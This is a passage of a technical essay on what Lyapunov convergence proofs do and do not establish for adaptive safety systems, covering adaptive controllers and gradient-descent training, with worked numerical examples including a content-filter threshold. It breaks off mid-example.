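# Lyapunov convergence proofs for adaptive safety systems: what they establish and what they do not

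## What a Lyapunov function proves

A Lyapunov function is used to show that a changing system settles down. It assigns a number, conventionally called V, to every state the system can be in. V is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else, and it does not rise as the system runs. If V keeps falling and a few technical conditions hold, the system approaches the resting point. The proof does not require working out the path the system takes. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced the method in his doctoral thesis of 1892.

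Adaptive safety systems use data to change their own safeguards while they run. For example, a flight controller may retune how strongly it reacts to an error, and an AI content filter may shift the threshold above which it blocks a message. Designers want to know that these adjustments will lead to good final settings, and they often argue for this by showing that a Lyapunov function V decreases with every adjustment.

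Lyapunov had the more modest aim of determining when a nonlinear system can be judged by its linear approximation, according to Kellett (2015), in *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method*. Western engineers took up the method mainly after Soviet texts appeared in English from the late 1950s. Kellett suspects that Sputnik contributed to the rush, and points to what look like hasty government translations, including one by the US Atomic Energy Commission. Kalman and Bertram (1960) presented the method to control engineers as the most general approach to stability then available. Researchers in adaptive control adopted it soon afterwards. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) recounts that the "MIT rule", an earlier gradient-based method for self-adjusting controllers, could make a system unstable, and that Lyapunov's method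 replaced it as the foundation of the field.

### State, dynamics and equilibrium

The *state* of a system is the list of quantities that, together with the system's *dynamics*, determines how it will evolve. The dynamics is the rule for how the state changes over time. An *equilibrium* is a state the system stays in once it is there.

Suppose, for example, that a content filter scores each message from 0 to 1 for likely harm and blocks everything above a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.9, which lets nearly everything through, and the designers want it at 0.5. Each step moves the threshold halfway to the target, from 0.9 to 0.7, then 0.6, then 0.55. If the error x is the threshold minus 0.5, then x(t+1) = x(t)/2, and the equilibrium is x = 0. Let V = x², the squared distance from the target. V falls to a quarter of its previous value at each step, from 0.16 to 0.04 to 0.01.

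The example assumes that 0.5, the target written into the rule, is the right one. If the rule had used 0.8 instead, the squared distance to 0.8 would fall in the same way, from 0.01 to 0.0025 and so on, and the filter would settle at 0.8.

The modeller chooses what goes into the state. If the filter uses a reading that is one step old, the current threshold alone no longer determines the next one, so the state needs two numbers instead of one. More generally, Mei and Bullo (2017) prove in *LaSalle Invariance Principle for Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* that a rule that computes a quantity's next value from its last m values is equivalent to a one-step rule on a list of m numbers.

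### Kinds of stability

"Stable" has several meanings. Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018), in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, give the standard definitions for systems that move in steps, with the equilibrium at zero.

- *Stability*: for every distance ε, however small, there is a distance δ such that a state that starts within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it for ever.
- *Asymptotic stability*: the equilibrium is stable, and states that start close enough also approach it in the limit.
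- *Exponential stability*: the approach has a guaranteed rate. The distance at time t is at most k·|x(0)|·e^(−λt), for some fixed positive k and λ.

We can distinguish most of these by changing one number in the filter's rule, the share s of the gap that each step closes. The rule is then x(t+1) = (1 − s)·x(t), and the original rule has s = 0.5.

| Share s | Threshold | V | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
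| 0.5 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.55 | 0.16, 0.04, 0.01, 0.0025 | exponentially stable |
| 1.5 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.6, 0.45 | 0.16, 0.04, 0.01, 0.0025 | exponentially stable |
| 2 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.16, 0.16, 0.16, 0.16 | stable only |
| 2.2 | 0.9, 0.02, 1.08, −0.19 | 0.16, 0.23, 0.33, 0.48 | unstable |

With s = 2, the threshold always stays as far from 0.5 as it began. With s = 1.5, it overshoots at every step, yet V takes exactly the same values as under the original rule. *Monotonic convergence* means that a particular quantity never increases as the system approaches its target, and any claim of it has to state which quantity. For s = 1.5, the distance to the target shrinks monotonically while the threshold itself moves up and down.

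Under the rule x(t+1) = x(t)/(1 + |x(t)|), zero is asymptotically stable, but the error does not shrink at an exponential rate. Starting from 0.4, the error falls to 0.286, 0.222 and then 0.182. It takes 98 steps to come within 0.01 of zero, compared with six steps if the error halves each time.

The *region of attraction* is the set of starting states from which the system reaches or converges to the equilibrium. For the halving rule this is every number, but the region is usually smaller. Mei and Bullo use a family of rules that includes x(t+1) = ½x(t)² + ½x(t), which has equilibria at 0 and 1. From 0.8, the state moves to 0.72, then 0.62, and converges to 0. From 1.2, it moves to 1.32, then 1.53, and keeps growing. The equilibrium at 0 is asymptotically stable, and its region of attraction is the interval between −2 and 1.

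Asymptotic stability guarantees that trajectories starting within some distance δ of the equilibrium converge to it, but δ could be too small to be useful. People have long complained that the classical definition doesn't match engineering needs. In connection with optimal control, *Applications of Liapunov Stability Theory* even raises the possibility of replacing it with "a more practical concept of stability".

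### Lyapunov's conditions

Let f be the update rule, so that x(t+1) = f(x(t)), and let V be a continuous function on some region around the equilibrium x = 0. Bof and colleagues state that the equilibrium is stable if V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 at every other state in the region, and no step raises V, so that V(f(x)) − V(x) ≤ 0. The equilibrium is asymptotically stable if each step also strictly lowers V everywhere in the region except at the equilibrium.

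In continuous time the system follows a differential equation, dx/dt = f(x), and the rate of change of V along the motion replaces the difference between steps. By the chain rule, this rate is the gradient of V multiplied by the velocity f(x). If the threshold moves towards its target with dx/dt = −x, then V = x² changes at the rate 2x·(−x) = −2x², which is negative except at x = 0.

Neither calculation uses the solution x(t). For the halving rule, V changes in a single step by x²/4 − x² = −¾x², which is negative for every nonzero x. Because this inequality doesn't depend on where the system started, it covers every starting state. A simulation checks only one starting state at a time, over a finite period.

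The argument that extends one step to all future time uses *sublevel sets*. A sublevel set contains all states where V is at or below a given value, and the system cannot leave it as long as V does not rise. The stability proof uses a ring around the equilibrium at distance ε. V is continuous and positive on the ring, so it has a positive minimum α there. Close enough to the equilibrium, V is below α. If the system starts there, V would have to rise for it to cross the ring, so it stays inside.

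In discrete time, the state moves in steps, so it could jump over the ring to a point where V is low again. The proof by Bof and colleagues does not address this possibility. Because f is continuous, a state near the equilibrium cannot move far in one step. One can therefore replace the ring with a band too wide to cross in a single step, and take α as the smallest value of V in the band.

Proving convergence requires a second argument. V decreases and cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit c. Suppose c were positive. The states the system could still visit would then form a closed and bounded set that excludes the equilibrium. The drop in V per step is continuous and positive on this set, so it has a smallest value γ greater than zero. After enough steps, the total drop would exceed V's starting value, which is impossible, so c must be zero. For the filter, each step reduces V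 by more than 0.0075 as long as V exceeds 0.01, so V takes at most 20 steps to fall from 0.16 to 0.01. It actually takes two steps, so the bound is crude, but we can derive it without solving for the system's trajectory.

The continuity condition is easy to overlook, but the theorem can fail without it. Software is full of if-then branches, and a single branch can break continuity. Suppose the filter halves its error when the error is 0.2 or less, and otherwise moves halfway towards an error of 0.2. From 0.4, the error goes to 0.3, 0.25 and 0.225, while V goes from 0.16 to 0.09, 0.0625 and 0.0506. V falls at every step, and would fall from every other nonzero error too, yet the threshold approaches 0.7 and never gets below it. The drops in V shrink towards zero while V stays above 0.04.

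Sublevel sets also determine how much of the region of attraction a given V can establish. For the earlier rule ½x² + ½x with V = x², V falls from every state between −3 and 1 other than zero, but some of those states don't converge. From −2.5 the system steps to 1.875, and V falls from 6.25 to 3.52. The next step takes the state to 2.70 and V to 7.26, and the state then grows without limit. The argument only works for sublevel sets that lie wholly inside the area where V falls, which for this V are the intervals around zero that reach less than 1 in each direction. The true region extends to −2. In general, as Hafstein notes in work on constructing such functions by linear programming, a Lyapunov function gives a lower bound on the region of attraction. To cover every possible start, V must also grow without limit as the state moves off to infinity, so that every sublevel set is bounded.

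### When V stalls

For many systems, the best available V never increases but sometimes stays constant for a step. Suppose the filter uses an old reading, so that the next error is half the *previous* error rather than half the current one, x(t+1) = x(t−1)/2. The state is now the pair (current error, previous error). Starting from (0.4, 0), the threshold takes the values 0.9, 0.5, 0.7, 0.5, 0.6. It reaches its target of 0.5 and then leaves it, because the pair is at equilibrium only when both errors are zero. If V is the sum of the two squared errors, its values are 0.16, 0.16, 0.04, 0.04, 0.01. Each step changes V by −¾ times the square of the previous error, so V stays constant whenever the previous error is zero. With this V, Lyapunov's conditions prove stability but not convergence.

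*LaSalle's invariance principle* can prove convergence in cases like this one. Joseph LaSalle published it in 1960, a year after Nikolai Krasovskii published the general result in the Soviet Union. In *An Invariance Principle in the Theory of Stability*, LaSalle (1966) used the idea to unify the classical theorems and their extensions. In the version that Mei and Bullo prove, an invariant set is one that the update rule maps exactly onto itself. If f and V are continuous, V never rises and the path stays bounded, the state approaches the largest invariant set among the states where the update leaves V unchanged.

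For the delayed filter, V does not change when the previous error is zero. The system can remain in such states only if the previous error is also zero at the next step. Since the next step's previous error is the current error, both errors must be zero. The equilibrium is therefore the only state where V can stay constant indefinitely, so the system converges to it.

The invariant set often contains more than one point. Suppose the halving filter also stores a second number w that its updates don't change, and let V = x² + w². V falls as long as x is not zero, so the state approaches the line x = 0, while w keeps its initial value. The error vanishes, but we can't conclude anything about the value of w. This is common in adaptive controllers, where w represents what the controller has yet to learn. *Formal verification of tilt estimation using the Rocq prover* (2026), which relies on a machine-checked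 proof of LaSalle's principle, also notes that the principle does not imply convergence to a single point.

### Converse theorems

Lyapunov's theorem derives stability from a function V, and *converse theorems* derive the existence of a V from stability. Kellett's survey traces converse theorems from a first general result by Persidskii, for plain stability, to José Luis Massera's 1949 theorem for asymptotic stability. In the mid-1950s Massera and Jaroslav Kurzweil independently showed that a system with continuous dynamics has an infinitely smooth V if its equilibrium attracts every starting state, uniformly in the starting time. By the end of the 1950s mathematicians had answered most of the converse question for ordinary differential equations.

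Massera constructed such a V by following the solution from each starting state and adding up a suitable function of its distance from the equilibrium over all future time. For the halving filter, with squared distances, the sum is 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.01 + … ≈ 0.213 from a start of 0.4, and (4/3)x² from a start of x. Each step removes the first term of the sum, so this V falls by exactly x². Bof and colleagues use the same method for exponentially stable systems in discrete time, where a finite number of terms is enough.

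So for these broad classes of systems, a V exists exactly when the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. Finding one proves stability but adds no physical knowledge. For a pendulum with friction, V may be the energy. In Massera's construction, V adds up the future errors the model predicts. Any asymptotically stable model in these classes has such a V, including a model of a filter that converges on a bad threshold.

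These constructions don't make V easy to find, because they use the solutions that the method was meant to avoid. Linear systems are the exception. If x(t+1) = A·x(t) for a matrix A, one tries V = xᵀPx and solves AᵀPA − P = −Q for P, where Q is any symmetric positive definite matrix (one for which xᵀQx is positive at every nonzero x). A positive definite solution exists exactly when the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. With A = ½ and Q = 1, the solution is P = 4/3, which matches Massera's tally.

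Kellett adds two qualifications. First, an equilibrium that is merely stable may have no time-independent V, even if the dynamics do not depend on time. Second, V need not fall at the same rate as the state converges, because any V for an asymptotically stable equilibrium can be rescaled to fall exponentially. For example, each step of the slow rule x/(1 + |x|) adds exactly 1 to 1/|x|. The function e^(−1/|x|), set to zero at x = 0, therefore loses 63 per cent of its value at every step, although the error still needs the same 98 steps. An exponential fall in V carries over to the state if V lies between two fixed positive multiples of the squared distance from the equilibrium, as x² does.

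### The safety argument in six premises

The case for an adaptive safety system adds several claims to the theorem to reach the conclusion that the real system moves steadily, as measured by V, into a safe condition. For the filter, the full argument has six premises. The fourth is the theorem's conclusion, which follows from the second and third given continuity and a suitable starting region.

1. **The state and the update rule capture the system.** The threshold and the halving rule are all one needs to know to say where the threshold goes next.
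2. **V is zero only at the target.** The squared distance x² vanishes at a threshold of 0.5 and nowhere else.
3. **Every update lowers V.** Away from the target, each step removes three quarters of the squared distance.
4. **So the state converges.** The threshold tends to 0.5.
5. **The target and the path to it are safe.** A threshold of 0.5 blocks what it ought to block, and whatever gets through at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 does no unacceptable harm. Engineers have a separate tool for the path, the barrier function, which proves that a system never leaves a chosen set of states.
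6. **The real system obeys the update rule.** The deployed software does move its threshold halfway to 0.5, every time.

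## The convergence proof for an adaptive controller

The filter's designers wrote their target, a threshold of 0.5, into the update rule. The designer of an adaptive controller usually can't do this, because the right setting depends on properties of the *plant* (the physical system being controlled) that nobody knows exactly. An aircraft's response to its control surfaces, for example, changes with speed and altitude. The controller therefore has to find a good setting from the errors that occur while it runs.

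In *model-reference adaptive control*, the designer chooses a reference model, a simple stable system that responds to commands the way the plant should. The plant and the model receive the same commands, and the controller adjusts its gains to reduce the tracking error e, which is the plant's output minus the model's.

### The MIT rule

The first popular recipe for the adjustment was the gradient method that Whitaker and colleagues published in 1958, later known as the MIT rule. For a single gain θ, Annaswamy and Fradkov write it as

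θ' = −g·e·(∂e/∂θ),

where a prime marks a rate of change over time and the positive number g, the adaptation gain, sets the speed. The product e·(∂e/∂θ) is the slope of e²/2 with respect to θ, so the rule always moves θ in the direction that reduces the squared error.

The weak point is the time a plant takes to respond. The current error depends on recent values of θ, while the slope describes what would happen if θ had always been constant. Annaswamy and Fradkov note that instability is a particular risk when the adjustment lags far enough behind the error measurement. According to Parks (1966), in *Liapunov redesign of model reference adaptive control systems*, the rule was popular because it was ready-made, but it rested on a heuristic. Theoretical analysis of the resulting loops was generally very difficult, and the simple cases people had analysed could become unstable for certain inputs.

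A short calculation shows how the input can matter. Let the plant be y'' + y' + y = θr, where r is the command, and let the model be the same equation with θ = 1. The slope ∂e/∂θ is then the model's output. For a constant command R this output settles at R, so with g = 1 the MIT rule becomes θ' = −R·e. Combining the equations gives

e''' + e'' + e' + R²·e = 0.

The Routh–Hurwitz criterion, a standard stability test, shows that the error dies out only if R² is below 1. With a command of 0.9, the error oscillates and slowly fades, but at 1.1 the oscillation grows, and at 2 it doubles about every 1.9 time units. An engineer who tested the system only at 0.9 would see it settle every time.

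### Deriving the update rule from V

Parks picked V first and then derived an update rule that makes V fall, instead of picking an update rule and then trying to analyse it. He extended work that Butchart and Shackcloth had presented at a symposium in Teddington in September 1965. Lindorff and Carroll (1972), in *Survey of Adaptive Control Using Liapunov Design*, also count Rang among the first to use the approach.

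The simplest version has a plant with one state x that follows x' = c·x + u, where u is the control input and c is an unknown constant. The reference model is x_m' = −a·x_m + r, with a positive decay rate a. The controller applies u = θx + r, so the plant follows x' = (c + θ)x + r. This matches the model exactly if θ equals the ideal gain θ* = −a − c, which is unknown because c is unknown. The tracking error is e = x − x_m, and the parameter error is p = θ − θ*.

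1. **Write down how the error changes.** Subtracting the model's equation from the plant's and replacing c + θ by p − a gives e' = −a·e + p·x. Without the term p·x, the error would simply decay.
2. **Choose V.** Let V = e²/2 + p²/(2g). It is zero only when both errors are zero.
3. **Differentiate V.** By the chain rule, V' = e·e' + p·p'/g. Inserting the first line gives V' = −a·e² + p·(e·x + p'/g).
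4. **Choose the update rule.** The second term could have either sign, and it contains the unknown p. It vanishes if p' = −g·e·x. Since θ* is constant, θ changes at the same rate as p, so the rule is θ' = −g·e·x.
5. **Read off the result.** What remains is V' = −a·e².

The fourth line makes the method practical because the update rule contains only e and x, which sensors can measure, even though the argument for it uses the unknown θ*. Annaswamy and Fradkov remark that, in hindsight, the MIT rule amounts to using only part of a Lyapunov function, because its cost function includes the tracking error but not the parameter error.

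This V also differs from the filter's in that nobody can calculate it while the controller runs, because it includes the parameter error, which depends on the unknown θ*. An engineer who knows a and records e can calculate how much V has decreased, but not its current value.

The same cancellation works for the example in which the MIT rule failed. One suitable V is 1.5e² + e·e' + e'² + p², with p = θ − 1, which gives the rule θ' = −(e/2 + e')·r. With a constant command R, the error follows e''' + e'' + (1 + R²)e' + (R²/2)e = 0, which is stable for every R. When R = 2, the amplitude of the oscillation now halves about every 2.4 time units. Lindorff and Carroll point out that large commands still reduce the damping in a design of this kind but cannot make the system unstable.

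The repaired rule needs e', the rate at which the error changes, and differentiating a noisy measurement amplifies the noise. Parks showed that rules for adjusting a gain don't need derivatives if the plant is "positive real", which roughly means that its output never lags a sinusoidal input by more than a quarter of a cycle. The second-order plant above can lag by nearly half a cycle, so it isn't positive real.

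### From a falling V to a vanishing error

The rate −a·e² is zero whenever e is zero, whatever p is. As with the delayed filter, V can therefore stop decreasing, here while the parameter error is still large, so Lyapunov's conditions prove only that the pair (e, p) is stable. LaSalle's principle could prove more if the command were constant, but it applies to systems whose dynamics do not change over time, and a varying command r(t) makes them change.

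The proof usually relies on *Barbalat's lemma*: if a function f(t) is uniformly continuous and has a finite integral from now to infinity, then f(t) tends to zero. Any function with a bounded slope is uniformly continuous.

Both conditions are needed. A curve could have a spike of height 1 at every whole-numbered time, with the first spike half a unit wide and each later one half as wide as the one before. The total area would be less than 1, yet the curve would keep returning to 1. A bounded slope rules this out because each return to a fixed positive height would have to last a minimum time and add a minimum area, so infinitely many returns would make the total area infinite.

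For the controller, f is e². The area is finite because V' = −a·e² and V cannot go below zero, so the integral of e² is at most V(0)/a. The slope of e² is 2e·e', and showing that it is bounded takes a chain of steps:

- V never exceeds V(0), so |e| is at most √(2V(0)) and |p| is at most √(2g·V(0)).
- If the command r is bounded, the stable reference model's state x_m is bounded too, and so is the plant's state x = e + x_m.
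- Then e' = −a·e + p·x is bounded, because everything on the right-hand side is.

The lemma now gives e² → 0, so the tracking error converges to zero, but it doesn't bound how long this takes. The total area under e² is bounded, but the argument allows much of that area to accumulate late.

### A worked case

Let the plant be x' = x + u, which is unstable without control. The reference model is at rest at zero with a = 1, and there is no command, so e = x and u = θx. The ideal gain is θ* = −2. With g = 1, the update rule is θ' = −x², and the plant follows x' = (1 + θ)x. At the start, x = 1 and θ = 0, so the controller applies no input.

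The quantity x² + (1 + θ)² starts at 2 and never changes, because its rate of change is 2(1 + θ)x² − 2(1 + θ)x² = 0. The system therefore moves along a circle of radius 1.41 in the plane of x and θ.

| Time | x | θ | Parameter error p | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.62 | 1.41 | −1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1.25 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.40 | −2.36 | −0.36 | 0.14 |
| limit | 0 | −2.41 | −0.41 | 0.086 |

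V falls throughout, but x first rises by 41 per cent. The plant is unstable until θ drops below −1, and until then V falls only because the parameter error shrinks faster than the tracking error grows. At time 1.25 the gain reaches its ideal value of −2 and continues past it, because the update rule responds to x, which is still 1, and does not depend on the ideal value.

A smaller initial error grows by a larger factor. From x = 0.1 and θ = 0 the constant quantity is 1.01, so x rises to 1.005, about ten times its starting value, and peaks at about time 3. From x = 0.01 it grows about a hundredfold. In both cases adaptation is slow at first because it is driven by x², which is tiny, while the unstable plant makes x grow exponentially. V does limit the peak, since |x| can never exceed √(2V(0)). From x = 0.1 this bound is about 2, nearly all of it due to the initial parameter error.

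Faster adaptation lowers the peak but leaves the gain θ far from its ideal value. With g = 100 and the original start at x = 1, the state peaks at 1.005, but θ settles at −11.05, more than nine units from the ideal. A gain that strong does no harm in this model, but real plants also have delays and fast dynamics that the model leaves out. Rohrs and colleagues later showed that adaptive controllers with convergence proofs can perform very badly when these are present.

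The proof also assumes that the designer knows the direction in which the input acts. Suppose the plant were x' = x − u and the designer had the sign wrong. The same controller then gives x' = (1 − θ)x with θ' = −x², so every adjustment makes the plant more unstable. From x = 1 and θ = 0, the solution is x = 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches 1.

Annaswamy and Fradkov give a proof with the same structure for plants with many states. They replace e² by eᵀPe, where P solves the continuous-time counterpart of the matrix equation above for linear systems. They assume that sensors measure every state, that some fixed setting of the gains would make the plant match the model, and that the designer knows the sign of the input gain. If sensors measure only the output, the standard design also requires stable zeros (which rules out plants that first react to an input in the wrong direction)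 and knowledge of the plant's order and relative degree, which measures how indirectly the input affects the output. When the relative degree is above one, the simple update rule no longer suffices, and researchers had to add error signals or filters.

### Tracking without learning

The proof doesn't guarantee that θ ends near its ideal value, although it ended fairly close in the worked case. If the same controller starts at x = 0.1 and θ = −0.9, the constant quantity is 0.02 and θ settles at −1.14, because the error vanishes before θ moves far. The state still goes to zero, but with θ at this final value, the controller returns the plant to rest at a rate of 0.14, about one-seventh of the reference model's rate.

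Having several adjustable gains adds a second difficulty. Suppose the controller for x' = x + u also scales the command r, so that u = θx + kr, and the model is x_m' = −x_m + r. The ideal gains are θ = −2 and k = 1. But under a constant command of r = 1, the plant settles at the correct output of x = 1 for any pair with θ + k = −1 and θ < −1, such as θ = −5 and k = 4. The measurements at rest are identical for all these pairs, so we can't use them to identify the ideal one.

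*Persistent excitation* is the condition that rules this out. It applies to the regressor φ, the list of signals that multiply the unknown parameters. For the controller with two gains, φ is the pair (x, r). A bounded φ is persistently exciting if there are a window length T and a level α, both positive, such that

∫ φφᵀ dτ ≥ α·I over every window from t to t + T,

where I is the identity matrix. In words, within every window the signals must vary enough to test every combination of parameters, and the strength of the test must not fade over time. The regressor (1, sin t) qualifies with T = 2π and α = π. The constant regressor (1, 1) fails for every T, because it cannot detect a change that raises one parameter and lowers the other by the same amount. In the worked case φ is just x, which fails because it tends to zero.

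Annaswamy and Fradkov describe persistent excitation as necessary and sufficient for the parameter estimates to converge to their true values. They also stress that satisfactory tracking doesn't require it, and they treat this as a strength because the controlled system behaves acceptably before the estimates converge, and even if they never do. This is an advantage for a controller that has to act immediately. However, the proof guarantees only that the error stays bounded and eventually vanishes. The error could still rise tenfold along the way, and whether that is acceptable depends on the plant.

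Good control tends to remove excitation, because a plant held steady produces steady signals. A controller for an unknown plant needs to probe it to learn and to act cautiously to keep it stable, and too much of either interferes with the other. Feldbaum identified this conflict in 1960 under the name "dual control".

In plain estimation, where the regressor comes from outside, the parameters converge exponentially when excitation is present. *Convergence Properties of Adaptive Systems and the Definition of Exponential Stability* (Jenkins, Annaswamy and colleagues, 2018) proves this with an explicit rate. For one unknown parameter and a constant regressor of 1, its formula guarantees that V at least halves in each time unit, though V actually falls to 14 per cent of its previous value.

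Engineers can choose the command in a control loop, but not the regressor, which includes the plant's own state and so depends on how far off the controller's current settings are. Jenkins and colleagues prove that a persistently exciting command or reference model makes the whole system converge from every starting point, but without a common exponential rate. They argue that people often wrongly conclude that the system is exponentially stable from every starting point. In parts of the state space the errors change arbitrarily slowly, and convergence is slower farther from the equilibrium.

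The scalar controller can illustrate such a region when the command and the model output are both constant at 1 and θ is the only unknown, so that the ideal value is again −2. If θ starts at −101, the overly strong gain holds x near 0.01. The tracking error is then about −0.99, almost as large as if the plant did not respond, but the update rate −e·x is only 0.0099. The gain takes roughly 5,100 time units to get within 1 of its ideal value, compared with about 58 from a start of −11, so an initial parameter error 11 times as large takes nearly 90 times as long to correct.

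The kind of convergence also affects robustness. If a system converges exponentially from every starting point, a small disturbance leaves it within a proportionally small distance of the equilibrium. Jenkins and colleagues point out that the weaker kind of convergence does not guarantee bounded errors under a disturbance for every starting point.

### Drift and bursting

The proof for the scalar controller assumed that no disturbance acts on the plant. Suppose a constant disturbance of 0.1 begins after the worked case has settled, so that x' = (1 + θ)x + 0.1. The state can no longer stay at zero, and since θ' = −x², the gain can only fall. The gain drifts from −2.41 to about −4.2 after 1,000 time units and to about −32 after a million. The tracking error keeps shrinking, so an operator who watches only the error sees steady improvement. V rises because the disturbance adds 0.1·x to its rate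 of change, which exceeds x² when x is below 0.1.

According to his survey with Carroll, Lindorff showed that a disturbance can leave the tracking error bounded while the adaptive gains grow without limit. Annaswamy and Fradkov later compared this effect to the wind-up of an integral controller, which keeps accumulating an error it cannot remove.

Drift becomes dangerous when it carries the gains across a stability boundary. Anderson analysed what happens then in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985), and Annaswamy and Fradkov describe his example. The discrete-time plant is y(t+1) = c·y(t) + b·u(t), with c and b unknown, and the controller should keep the output y at 1. With two adjustable gains, the closed loop is y(t+1) = m·y(t) + h, where the first gain determines m and the second determines h.

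The output can stay constant at 1 whenever m + h = 1. The ideal setting, m = 0 and h = 1, meets this condition, but so does m = −0.9 and h = 1.9. The two settings respond differently to a disturbance, because each step multiplies any deviation from 1 by m. At m = 0, the deviation disappears in one step. At m = −0.9, it changes sign and shrinks by a tenth at each step. If m is below −1, it changes sign and grows at each step.

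A burst then develops in four stages.

- **Calm.** The output stays near 1 for a long time. The regressor is almost constant, so the data identify only the sum m + h.
- **Drift.** Small disturbances move the gains along the line m + h = 1. The output hardly changes, so no error arises that would push them back.
- **Burst.** The drift takes m to −1 or past it. If m reached −1.1 and stayed there, a deviation of 0.01 would grow to more than 1 within 49 steps, swinging from one side of the target to the other.
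- **Recovery.** The oscillation makes the regressor vary, which supplies the missing excitation. The update rule moves the gains back to a stable setting and the output calms down.

The new setting is usually another arbitrary point on the line, so the sequence can repeat. This is consistent with the convergence theorem, which covers the case without disturbances. A long quiet record is weak evidence that the gains are good, since a system about to burst can have the same record.

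Bursting can also occur in systems other than Anderson's plant. In *Bursting scenaria in adaptive algorithms* (1997), Tsakalis constructed a general bursting scenario for a wide class of estimation algorithms and derived a lower bound on how bad their worst-case performance must be when there are perturbations and too little excitation. Annaswamy and Fradkov expect bursting in any dynamic system that tries to identify and control a plant simultaneously.

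One remedy is to keep the excitation large compared with the disturbance, which means deliberately shaking the plant. Another is to add a leak to the update rule that pulls the gain towards zero. Lindorff and Carroll describe such a rule by Narendra and colleagues, which keeps both errors bounded under a disturbance but no longer guarantees that they converge to zero, even without a disturbance. In the worked case, the leaky rule θ' = −x² − 0.01θ has a resting point at θ = −1 and x = 0.1, where the leak and the adaptation cancel and the tracking error stays at 0.1. This is an example of *ultimate boundedness*, in which the error ends up within a known distance of zero but need not reach it.

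### Which quantities converge

For the controller without a leak, the guarantees depend on the disturbance and on the excitation.

| Quantity | No disturbance | No disturbance, regressor persistently exciting | Lasting disturbance, no excitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | never rises, tends to a limit that may be above zero | never rises, tends to zero | can rise |
| Tracking error e | tends to zero, may grow first | tends to zero, may grow first | can burst |
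| Parameter error p | stays bounded | tends to zero | can drift without limit |

Without disturbance or excitation, V has a limit and e tends to zero, so p²/(2g) also has a limit. With a single gain, θ therefore settles at a constant, as it did at −2.41. With several gains, the proof shows only that a weighted distance between the estimates and their ideal values settles. The adjustments become ever slower, but the proof does not establish whether the individual gains settle at fixed values.

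V is also the only quantity in the first column that the proof shows to fall monotonically. Some discrete-time methods have stronger guarantees. For the projection algorithm, which scales each correction by the size of the regressor, Annaswamy and Fradkov state that without noise the distance between the estimates and the true parameters never increases. The continuous controller lacks this property. In the worked case, that distance fell from 2 to 0 and then rose to 0.41.

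## Convergence proofs for learning algorithms

Just as an adaptive controller adjusts a few gains to reduce a tracking error, a machine-learning algorithm adjusts up to billions of numbers, called weights, to reduce a *loss*, which measures how badly a model fits its data. The loss has a lowest possible value and training is meant to reduce it, so it is a natural candidate for V. Engineers can also calculate the loss during training, unlike the controller's V.

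### The loss as a Lyapunov function

*Gradient descent* moves the weights w against the slope of the loss f:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η·∇f(w(t)).

The gradient ∇f points in the direction of steepest increase, and the step size η (the learning rate) sets how far the weights move. A step that is too long can overshoot a minimum and increase the loss, so a proof needs a limit on how sharply the loss curves.

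Suppose the curvature never exceeds L in any direction. A move d then changes the loss by at most ∇f·d + (L/2)|d|². Substituting d = −η∇f gives the *descent lemma*:

f(w(t+1)) ≤ f(w(t)) − η(1 − ηL/2)·|∇f(w(t))|².

When the step size η is below 2/L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, gradient descent lowers the loss f at every step except where the gradient is zero. Let f_min be the loss at a minimum with no other points of zero gradient nearby. Then V = f − f_min meets Lyapunov's conditions near that minimum, so the minimum is asymptotically stable.

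For the loss 5w², the gradient is 10w and L is 10, so the step size limit is 0.2. A step size of 0.15 takes w to w − 1.5w = −0.5w, which halves the distance to the minimum each time. From w = 1, the loss goes from 5 to 1.25 to 0.31. As in the content filter example with s = 1.5, w overshoots at every step while V falls. A step size of 0.25 takes w to −1.5w, and the loss goes from 5 to 11.25 to 25.3. At exactly 0.2, w jumps between 1 and −1 forever.

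Far from a minimum, the lemma shows only that the gradient must tend to zero, because the loss can fall by only a limited total amount. The gradient is also zero at poor local minima and at saddle points. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition excludes these by requiring |∇f|² ≥ 2μ(f − f_min) for some positive μ. Each step then removes at least a fixed share of the excess loss. For 5w² we can take μ = 10, and at step size 0.15 the guaranteed share is 75 per cent, which is also the actual share. Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, covers convergence under this condition and under several versions of convexity. Deep networks have no such guarantee in general. *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (2024) proves that two standard training methods fail to reach the lowest possible loss.

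### Training at the edge of stability

Nobody knows L in advance for a neural network, and the curvature changes as the weights move. Classical analysis requires the *sharpness*, the largest curvature at the current weights, to stay below 2/η. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues measured whether it does in real training runs in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021).

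Cohen and colleagues used full-batch gradient descent, which computes the gradient from all the training data and so has no sampling noise. In one run they trained a small network on 5,000 images with a step size of 0.01, for which the threshold is 200. The sharpness climbed until it reached 200. The weights then began to oscillate more and more widely along the sharpest direction, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. On a quadratic loss the run would have diverged. Instead, the sharpness stayed at or just above 200, and the loss fluctuated from step to step but kept falling over long periods. They named this regime the *edge of stability*.

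The same pattern appeared in eleven network designs and in a small language model. In another run, the step size was cut from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps, and the sharpness immediately started rising towards the new threshold of 300, so the larger step size had been limiting it.

A smaller step size can make the descent lemma apply again, but training can then take far more steps. For one standard image network, Cohen and colleagues calculated that the sharpness would rise from 6.3 to 2,227.6 if the steps were tiny. A step size that always satisfied the lemma's condition would have to be below 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 at a step size of 0.16. They also tried resetting the step size to 1/sharpness at every step, which makes the loss fall each time, but a fixed step size that often raised the loss did much better.

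A simplified version of an example in Berthier (2026), *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, shows why the oscillation doesn't run away. Take two weights, x and y, and the loss ½yx² − εy with a small positive ε. This is a valley along the y-axis whose walls have curvature y. Gradient descent gives

x → (1 − ηy)·x and y → y + η(ε − x²/2).

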